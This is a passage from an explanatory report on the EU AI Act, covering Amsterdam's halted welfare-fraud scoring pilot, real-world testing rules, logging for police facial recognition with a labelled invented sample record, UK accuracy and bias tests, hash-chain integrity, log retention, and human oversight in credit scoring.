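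In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why good test results did not carry over

One likely cause was a change in population. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The table implies that among Dutch applicants the model flagged about 44% of the applications that deserved investigation and 26% of the rest. At those rates, 40% of the flags are wrong when 47% of applications deserve investigation, but 89% would be wrong if only 7% did. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low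 for the pilot. The city could have raised it, though the model would then have missed more applications that deserved investigation. But a low threshold doesn't by itself explain why the bias changed direction.

The labels were another weakness because they came only from people the city had already chosen to investigate. They contained no information about applicants whom caseworkers had let through. If investigators had judged one group too harshly, their mistakes would count as correct answers in both training and testing, and a model could score well by repeating them. The pilot was also the first test on applications that could not have influenced the correction, because they arrived after it.

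Small numbers make any result on bias uncertain. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged one in ten of 1,600 applicants, and half of the applicants were women. If it had wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, that would mean about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in five. This may be why the city called its analysis inconclusive. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics are smaller still. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against women with a migration background.

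Nobody has established which of these problems caused the reversal.

### What the AI Act allows before launch

A test on real people under Article 60 does not count as putting the system into service. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires the provider to write a plan covering the test's aims, method, location, population, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may go ahead, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The provider must also register the test. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.

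Participants must give informed consent before the test. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. In law enforcement, the provider may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then not affect participants negatively, and the provider must delete their data afterwards. In every case, people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The authority can inspect without notice and, under Article 76, suspend or end the test. After a serious incident, the provider must immediately reduce the danger or halt the test, and it is liable for any damage.

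Article 60's consent requirement would be the main obstacle to a pilot like Amsterdam's. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may not feel free to refuse. Applicants with something to hide are also the most likely to refuse, so the test could miss the cases that the model should find. The exception for law enforcement would probably not help, because the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, and checking a benefit application is largely administrative. A silent trial, in which the model scores applications but nobody acts on the scores, would spare applicants the consequences, but Article 60 has no explicit exception for such trials.

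The other option is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, in which the provider and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system under supervision. The plan may include tests on real people, and since the 2026 amendment it must incorporate the Article 60 plan where there is one. Every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required. At the end, the authority writes a report that the provider can use in its conformity assessment. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage.

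Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data from other sources to develop certain systems in the public interest. The processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes as particularly challenging. A city could perhaps score old applications under Article 59, but it could not use the scores to choose whom to investigate. For real-world tests in a sandbox, the authority may waive the time limit. According to AGORA's copy of Article 76, it may also waive the condition that protects people vulnerable because of age or disability.

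The 2026 extension of Article 60 to regulated products covers only Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices and lifts. The amending law added a separate Article 60a for Section B, which now also includes machinery. Member states may permit tests of AI in these products after adopting a framework and notifying the Commission. The provider and the authority must agree on a plan for each test. Most of Article 60's safeguards apply, but not the requirement that people can reverse the AI's output, presumably because some outputs, such as an emergency stop, cannot be undone.

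### Test evidence and evidence from live use

Tests on stored data are inexpensive, repeatable and harmless. A provider can include thousands of difficult cases and run the same test on every new version. But they compare the model's output with existing labels, usually from an earlier population. A live test adds current applicants, the staff who will use the system and the real workload. It can supply the technical file with current error rates, the share of flags that staff reject and a check that the logs record both. In Amsterdam, the live test revealed the rise in investigations, which the earlier tests had not predicted.

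As with the CV tool, a live test can reveal the errors that the model missed only if investigators also check a random sample of unflagged applications, which here means investigating people whom nobody suspects. For a fair comparison, caseworkers must make their own selection without seeing the model's scores. The provider should also decide in advance what size of gap would end the project.

Even a well-designed six-month test can't show how the system will perform in its third year. The mix of applicants may change, and staff who checked every flag carefully during a trial may later accept most of them out of habit. Retraining the model on investigations it selected could create a feedback loop. Rare errors may not occur during the test. Only operating records from after launch can provide evidence on these matters.

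### Did the safeguards work?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw it as a scientific trial that the city would end if the model failed. The city ended it after a few months, before the model went into routine use. On this view, the process worked because the live test exposed faults that earlier tests had missed, and those faults affected few people. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

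Critics had objected long before there were any results. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called on the city to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued. De Zwart considered the problems unfixable. In November 2023 he advised the city to abandon the model because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was needed.

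The pilot supports the critics on whether the model was needed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective", and an ineffective model cannot justify even a small risk of discrimination. The pilot is weaker evidence that every such model must be unfair, since the city tried only one correction and one threshold on live applications. No pilot of 1,600 applications could have met the alderman's demand for certainty, and neither could the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by stopping, the city chose to return to a process with its own biases. The city has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

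The Participation Council objected to profiling welfare applicants at all, so better test results would not have answered its objection. Whether to profile applicants was a political question, and the city council could have debated it before the developers spent years on the model. Instead, councillors learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

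## Facial recognition in public places: what must be logged

Amsterdam could count the errors in its pilot because it had recorded which applications the model flagged and what staff found when they checked them. Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to log events, but for most systems the provider decides which events to record. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database.

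In a typical system, such as a police camera at a railway station, software finds the faces in the video, converts each into a string of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist, a list of people the police are looking for. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and if the score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an officer. A lower threshold finds more of the people on the list but also produces more false matches.

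The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, they normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority first. They may also use facial recognition on recorded images, under looser conditions.

### Three purposes and four items

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logging for three purposes. One is to help people recognise when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification. At the station, a sudden rise in alerts that officers reject would be a warning sign, and a new version of the matching software might be a substantial modification.

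Logs must also support the provider's post-market monitoring, for instance by letting it compare false alert rates across cameras and software releases. The provider may not get this data from police customers. AESIA's guide to record-keeping (2025) reproduces the relevant rule, which excludes sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities from the provider's duty to collect operating data. The provider of a police system should therefore agree in the contract on totals that the police can share, such as false alerts per camera per month.

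Finally, logs must help the deployer monitor the system so that it can report risks to the provider and the authorities. For example, if the log contains no faces from one camera after nine o'clock, the station's operators know to check that camera.

For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) adds four minimum items:

- The period of each use, with the date and time of its start and end.
- The reference database that the system searched.
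- The input data that led to a match, such as the image of a face.
- The identity of the people who verified the result. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for the police.

An investigator can use these items to establish which list the system searched, which face triggered the alert and who approved the match. The required items don't include the similarity score, the threshold or the software version. They also exclude faces that matched nobody, which protects passers-by but means that an investigator can't use the log to find wanted people whom the system missed.

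The list doesn't include the number of faces scanned either, and without that number nobody can calculate how often the system gives a false alert. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false, which it gives as a false positive rate of 0.0003%. That rate implies that the cameras scanned roughly 3 million faces.

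### A log of one match

The table shows a full record of a false match at an invented station in March 2028. The letters mark the items that Article 12(3) requires. An investigator would also need the other fields.

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use (a) | Session 0314-A, 14 March 2028, 07:00:04 to 13:02:51 (UTC+1) | Check that the police kept to the authorised hours |
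| Reference database (b) | "Serious crime, northern region" | Check that the search had a lawful purpose |
| Input data (c) | Face image 88213, taken at 08:17:42 | Repeat the comparison |
| People who verified (d) | Officers 4471 and 2096, both "match confirmed", 08:18:19 | Ask why they approved it |
| Watchlist version | Version 31, 1,204 images, loaded at 05:30 | Reconstruct a list that changes daily |
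| Match and score | Watchlist image 0877, score 0.634 | See how narrowly the face passed |
| Threshold | 0.62; administrator 12 lowered it from 0.64 on 2 March | Find out whether a setting caused the alert |
| Software | Matcher 4.2.1, face detector 5.0, minimum of 60 pixels between the eyes | Find the tests that apply to this version |
| Camera | Camera 3, east entrance | Look for faults in lighting or position |
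| Faces processed | 9,480 in the session | Calculate the rate of false alerts |
| Action taken | Officer 3310 stopped the person at 08:21, checked an identity card and ended the stop at 08:27; result: wrong person | Learn that the match was false and what it cost |

In this case, the system raised the alert because the threshold had been lowered. The score of 0.634 was below the old setting of 0.64, which would not have produced an alert.

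The system has to log this information in separate entries, linked by session and image number, because at 08:17 nobody knows when the session will end or what the officer will find. The action is the hardest field to fill because the software can't observe it. If an officer must enter a result before the alert closes, the field will rarely be empty, though it may still be wrong.

AESIA's guide supports most of the additions. Its list of common log fields includes the model's version and configuration. Its sample biometric record, for a system that records when employees arrive at work, includes the confidence level, the camera, the location and any software updates. It is doubtful whether that system performs "remote" identification, since employees present their faces to a time clock, but the same fields would be useful at a station.

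A completed record from a trial run is better evidence for the conformity assessment than a description of the log's format. The provider could put an employee's face on a test watchlist, have her walk past the camera, and compare every field in the resulting record with what happened. It should also disconnect the network and fill the disk to check whether the system loses entries.

### What the two logging standards ask for

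ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems of all kinds. The draft text in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) makes risk the basis for deciding what to log and how often. It groups the triggers, the occasions for writing an entry, into three categories:

- Operation: software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring: signs of bias, inputs of a kind the system was not built for, and drift, a gradual change in the model's performance.
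- Human oversight: interventions by the people who supervise the system, such as an officer rejecting a match.

The provider must explain these choices in the technical documentation and state what happens when the log's memory is full. It must also justify the precision of its timestamps, because if the clocks of two devices differ by 40 seconds, an officer may appear to have confirmed a match before the camera captured the face.

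According to a summary by VDE (2025), a German association for electrical engineering, the draft requires the log entry for an error to contain the code, the message, the severity and what the system did next, such as retrying or alerting a person. The entry must also identify the component and, where privacy permits, the user. Only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage, with secure backups. The organisation must specify who may read, write or delete entries. Outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

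The European draft, prEN 18229-1, applies this general material to Article 12. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which contains the opening pages of the May 2026 text, traceability means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. They must be able to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Verifying this at the station requires the software version and settings, so the draft supports logging them even though Article 12(3) does not mention them.

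The draft has separate clauses for each of the four items in Article 12(3). It defines a period of use as the continuous time during which the system is active and identifying people, so a six-hour deployment counts as one period. It also tells providers to keep reassessing which events they log. The reason, according to ISO/IEC's draft, is that developers often learn what they needed to log only once the system is running.

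Neither standard gives a presumption of conformity yet. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had entered the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one links it to the Act's requirements. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, six months before the Annex III duties begin, after which the Commission must still cite it.

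Many descriptions of prEN 18229-1 are out of date. In December 2025 AESIA still listed it as "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight", and VDE's summary from the same month also describes the earlier, wider draft. The title and scope of the May 2026 version mention only logging. Providers who planned to use it for transparency under Article 13 or human oversight under Article 14 will need another standard or their own methods.

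### Why the settings belong in the log

British tests show how much a match depends on the system's settings. The AI Act does not bind British police, but the UK government plans a separate law and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

#### The field test of live cameras

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a field test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In July and August 2022, about 400 volunteers who were not on the police watchlists walked past police cameras during five live deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video through the same software, NEC's Neoface V4, with two test watchlists. One held about 178,000 police custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black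 and White people and between men and women. The other held the same photographs plus those of the volunteers. The replays gave the software about 4,000 chances to recognise a volunteer and about 4,000 chances to confuse one with somebody else.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False matches | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
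| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, two thirds of the falsely matched people were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29% of the walks past the cameras. Mansfield found this imbalance statistically significant. He found no significant imbalance at 0.60 and recommended that threshold or a higher one. However, only six people were falsely matched at 0.60, so the test could have missed a considerable difference.

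The size of the watchlist also matters, because each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. Mansfield estimated that a watchlist of 10,000 would reduce the rates by a factor of 17.8. If 35,000 people passed the cameras in a day, as in one of the Oxford Street deployments, the reduced rates would produce about 5 false alerts at a threshold of 0.60 and 23 at 0.56.

Results also depend on the cameras and the software's image settings, not only on the threshold and the watchlist. In London, when the laboratory let the software accept slightly poorer images of faces, recognition at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, and false matches rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in extreme heat, and the police replaced them without the usual adjustments. Recognition dropped until the laboratory changed the settings to allow for smaller faces and less frontal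 views. An investigator who knew only the threshold could not have explained the drop.

The Metropolitan Police's rate of 0.0003% is about fifty times lower than Mansfield's estimate for a watchlist of 10,000, even though POST reports the same threshold of 0.6. Differences in the software version, detection settings, watchlists or crowds may explain the gap, but checking this would require these details for each deployment.

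#### The test of the national database

The National Physical Laboratory also tested the software that officers use to compare an image, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from 2022 and a balanced set of about 180,000 custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the set and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

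Without a threshold, the correct person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold. A false match here is a search for someone not in the set that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
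| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for White women. This ratio is imprecise because the figure for White women probably rests on a single search, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but left another disparity: the software found 98% of the Asian people in the set, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people.

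These errors put people in the database at risk of becoming suspects because they resemble someone else. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of this group if searches followed the pattern of police arrests. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but they would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

The test is a limited guide to real searches because its photographs were mostly clear, unlike many images from security cameras, and because the real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives more opportunities for false matches. The laboratory also warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not comparable. A threshold of 0.60 was cautious for Neoface but would be very lax for the Cognitec software, so a log entry that gives a threshold without naming the software is nearly useless.

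#### A threshold that changed twice

The police changed this threshold twice within about a month. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The change cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

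The forces' concern was reasonable, because a higher threshold also misses some real suspects. But the figures do not show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. A log of each candidate's score and the investigators' conclusion could have supplied that number and given the chiefs a better basis for their decision.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the operational threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-match rate for Black women ranges from 10% to more than 70%. Someone wrongly identified in one of the roughly 25,000 searches each month would need the exact threshold to judge how much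 weight the match deserved.

The software version matters for the same reason. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020, and version 5.9 was current when the Home Office published the results in December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. Unless the logs distinguish the two algorithms, nobody can check whether the new one does better in practice.

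The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every potential match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of an inspection that found that this safeguard was applied unevenly. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without making enough further enquiries. Some users uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. To find such cases, an inspector needs the submitted image and a record of what officers did next.

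Outside supervision was also slow. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs did.

### Who keeps the logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

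Who controls the logs depends largely on where the software runs. If the station system runs on police servers, the police hold the logs and the provider may have none. If it runs in the provider's cloud, the provider might hold the scores and software versions while the police hold the officers' decisions. The two sets of records are of little use unless they share an identifier and are kept for the same period, so the contract should specify both.

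The minimum retention period for logs is much shorter than the ten years for which the provider must keep its technical documentation. An inspector who investigates a wrongful arrest a year later may therefore find all the pre-launch test reports but no log of the arrest.

### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

A log is weak evidence if the people it might incriminate can edit it. A common protection is a hash chain, which uses a hash function to turn any data into a short code, such as 64 letters and digits. Even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different code, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible.

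In a hash chain, the system calculates each code from the new entry together with the previous code. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries and H is the hash function, then:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), and so on.

If an administrator later changes the threshold in the sample record from 0.62 to 0.64 to hide the change of setting, the codes for that entry and all later entries will no longer match. An inspector can detect this by recalculating the chain.

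An administrator who controls the whole log could also alter an entry and recalculate every later code, which would make the chain consistent again. The police must therefore regularly deposit the latest code with someone outside their control, such as the supervisory authority. If they do so every evening, nobody can secretly alter the entries up to that evening, but newer entries remain vulnerable until the next deposit.

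In ISO/IEC's draft, integrity checking means ensuring that log data are accurate, complete and free from tampering. A hash chain addresses only tampering. If the camera's clock is wrong, or an officer enters "match confirmed" without looking, the chain preserves the false entry without detecting the error.

A chain also cannot prove that the log is complete. It exposes the removal of an entry that was already in the chain when the police deposited the code, but not the absence of an event that the system never recorded. If someone switches off logging for ten minutes, the next entry follows the last one as usual. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the logging software assigns the numbers, because it doesn't number events it doesn't record.

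To detect false or missing entries, an inspector needs a source that does not depend on the log, such as officers' body camera footage or written reports of stops. In the field test in London and Cardiff, staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge each time the volunteer walked past the cameras. By comparing the scans with the software's list of matches, the laboratory could count the people the software had missed. A police force could do something similar by occasionally sending a volunteer on a test watchlist past its cameras and checking that the alert appears in the log.

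### How long to keep the logs

The case for early deletion is that the log shows people's faces and where and when they were seen. If most alerts are correct, the log is a record of suspects' movements. The false matches are images of people whom the police had no reason to record. A leak could harm people for life because they can't change their faces. EU data protection law, including the separate rules for the police, forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires.

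British experience also gives reason to doubt that the police will delete data on time. Computer Weekly reports that a review found "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully retained custody images in the Police National Database. A former biometrics commissioner put the number at probably several million. Keeping these images can cause further harm because each search may turn the people in them into suspects.

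The argument for keeping logs for a long time is that errors often come to light late. A defendant may learn only at trial, a year after the arrest, that the case began with a facial match. If a harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires the provider to arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

Bias takes even longer to detect because it shows only across many cases. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of ten false alerts a year, six months of logs would contain about five, far too few to compare groups, and even ten years of logs would contain only about a hundred.

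The two sides are partly concerned with different log fields. The software version, threshold, camera and number of faces do not identify passers-by, so the police could keep them for as long as the system is in use and for some years after. If officers stopped nobody after a false alert, the police could delete the image after a short period for complaints. If officers stopped or arrested someone, the police should keep the image until any complaint or court case is over. Deleting an image need not break the hash chain if the chain contains a code for the image rather than the image itself.

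Once the image is deleted, nobody can check whether the officers were right to call the alert false. Comparing ethnic groups also requires sensitive data that the police might otherwise not keep. An independent reviewer could examine a sample before deletion and keep only totals for each group. Those totals would be enough to monitor bias, but not to reopen an individual case.

In an emergency, the police may start a live search before they have authorisation. If the court or authority then refuses authorisation, Article 5 of the Act requires them to stop and immediately discard all the data, results and outputs. Read literally, this could include the log entries that show how many people the unauthorised search affected. National law could avoid this by requiring the police to keep the counts and settings, which do not identify those people.

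## Credit scoring: proving that human oversight works

A facial recognition log can show that two officers confirmed a match, but not whether either compared the faces. The same doubt arises when a bank employee confirms a computer's recommendation to refuse a loan. European courts have examined how much of such a decision a person really makes, though under data protection law rather than the AI Act.

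### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. The leading case on such scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). It began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

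The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal properly, because SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing and the bank generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

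The constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on a German court's description of how banks behave, in which a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Later claimants had to prove that the score had led to their own refusals, usually without access to the lender's files. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred this link in March 2025 from the commercial use of the score and letters from banks. The Munich Higher Regional Court was stricter that September. It required claimants to prove that a particular decision rested decisively and exclusively on the score, according to the summary in Gesetze Bayern's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche* (2025).

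Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased this burden on 21 October 2026. If a business refuses a contract soon after receiving a score, courts now presume that the score was the reason (Hubrig, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026). The court also ruled that only people for whom the score had real consequences have a right to a detailed explanation. It sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

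Rebutting the presumption requires evidence that staff used their own judgment. A bank's records could provide it, for example by showing that employees regularly approved applicants with low scores after checking their income.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that score people's creditworthiness, except those that only detect financial fraud. It requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

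- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The provider can demonstrate some of these abilities in a trial, for instance by having an employee reverse a refusal. Interpretation is harder to demonstrate when the score comes from an outside agency, because an employee who sees only a score of 85.96% can't tell whether it reflects an unpaid bill or confusion with someone of the same name. A consumer with this score failed to get a loan, and the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA must explain the factors behind the score and their weights, according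 to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, but not for credit scoring. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because if each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. If the second person simply trusts the first, the pair will still miss 40%. To keep the checks independent, the provider could hide the first verdict until the second person has decided.

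The provider builds some oversight measures into the system, such as a screen that shows the main reasons for a score, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, a bank that deploys the system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank remains free to organise its own staff, so the provider can't easily control how many applications each employee has to review in an hour. The bank must also monitor the system, but complying with the governance rules of financial law counts as fulfilling that duty.

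This division is less clear when a bank only buys scores. The agency runs the software, so a court might treat the agency as both provider and deployer, and the bank as only a recipient of the output. Article 26 would then not require the bank to appoint anyone to check the scores, even though only the bank's employees see the rest of the application.

### Twelve overrides in 10,000 decisions

Suppose a bank's system recommends approval or refusal for 10,000 loan applications, and an employee confirms or overrides each recommendation. The log shows 12 overrides. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong and c the share of wrong recommendations that staff catch. If all 12 overrides were justified, then:

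10,000 × e × c = 12

Many values of e and c fit this equation. The system could have been wrong 15 times, with staff catching 80% of the errors and missing 3, or wrong 300 times, with staff catching 4% and missing 288. The log would look the same in both cases, so an assessor can't use it to tell a good model from inattentive staff.

To tell them apart, the bank needs cases with a known answer. It could take 200 old applications and plant an error in 20 of them, such as an income with a missing digit, while leaving the correct payslip in the file. It would then count how many of the resulting wrong recommendations the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

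Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find 16 of the 20 on average, with about a 0.3% chance of finding 10 or fewer. Reviewers who catch 4% would find about one on average, with about a 0.1% chance of finding five or more. Twenty errors are therefore enough to separate these two groups.

They are not enough for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch a share p of n planted errors, Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives the 95% confidence interval, with z = 1.96:

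[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies the formula to three possible results. The estimated number of errors that staff missed in the 10,000 ordinary decisions is the 12 overrides divided by the catch rate, minus the 12 errors that staff caught.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Errors missed in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% | 3 (1 to 9) |
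| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% | 12 (5 to 28) |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% | 228 (about 40 to 1,300) |

The bank would need roughly 60 planted errors to estimate a true rate of 80% to within about 10 percentage points, and about 250 to get within 5 points. It should also spread them across its staff, because it would learn little about 30 employees from testing two of their careful colleagues.

The other 180 cases matter too, since someone who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 errors. Suppose the reviewers wrongly override 9 of these 180 correct recommendations, or 5%. At that rate they would have made about 500 wrong overrides in 10,000 ordinary decisions, but the log contains only 12 overrides of any kind. They were evidently much more suspicious during the test than in their normal work, so they usually catch a smaller share of errors than they did in the test. The bank can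 reduce this problem by adding one or two unannounced test cases a week to the daily workload and making sure that no letters go out for them.

Planted errors can only measure whether staff notice mistakes that are visible in a file. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. If the system scores a whole group of applicants slightly too low, each file may look normal.

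### Experiments with professional reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how people respond to discriminatory advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to play job and loan applicants. The job was adding up numbers for five minutes. For the loan, participants received 100 units of game money, which tripled to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

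In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 received no advice, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, according to their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

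Even when a model strongly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. The table shows the average amount repaid per 100 units lent and the average number of correct sums.

| Task and advice | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
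| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and the advice did not improve their results. They would have done better by following the AI, but they rejected nearly half of its strongest recommendations. An inspector reading a log of the experiment might mistake these rejections for careful oversight, so a high override rate is no more conclusive than a low one.

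The professionals did not filter out the AI's bias either. Those who used a generic model chose Italians less often. The fair models did not remove German participants' existing bias against Italians. Without advice, participants favoured women. The fair models reduced this preference in both of the team's accounts, but the accounts differ on the effect of the generic models. According to the conference paper, the generic models turned the preference into discrimination against women, whereas in the full report's detailed analysis this reversal appears only among male participants.

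The professionals' accounts of their own behaviour were of little use. Those who reported relying on the AI were not significantly more likely to follow it. Participants rated the generic and fair models as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using. A bank therefore can't prove effective oversight with a staff survey, and a certificate of training on automation bias would not be much better.

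The experiment was very different from real lending. The applicants did artificial tasks for small sums, and the professionals had no documents to check and no experience of predicting such results. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the freedom to disagree do not guarantee effective oversight, but it can't show how many errors a trained loan officer would catch.

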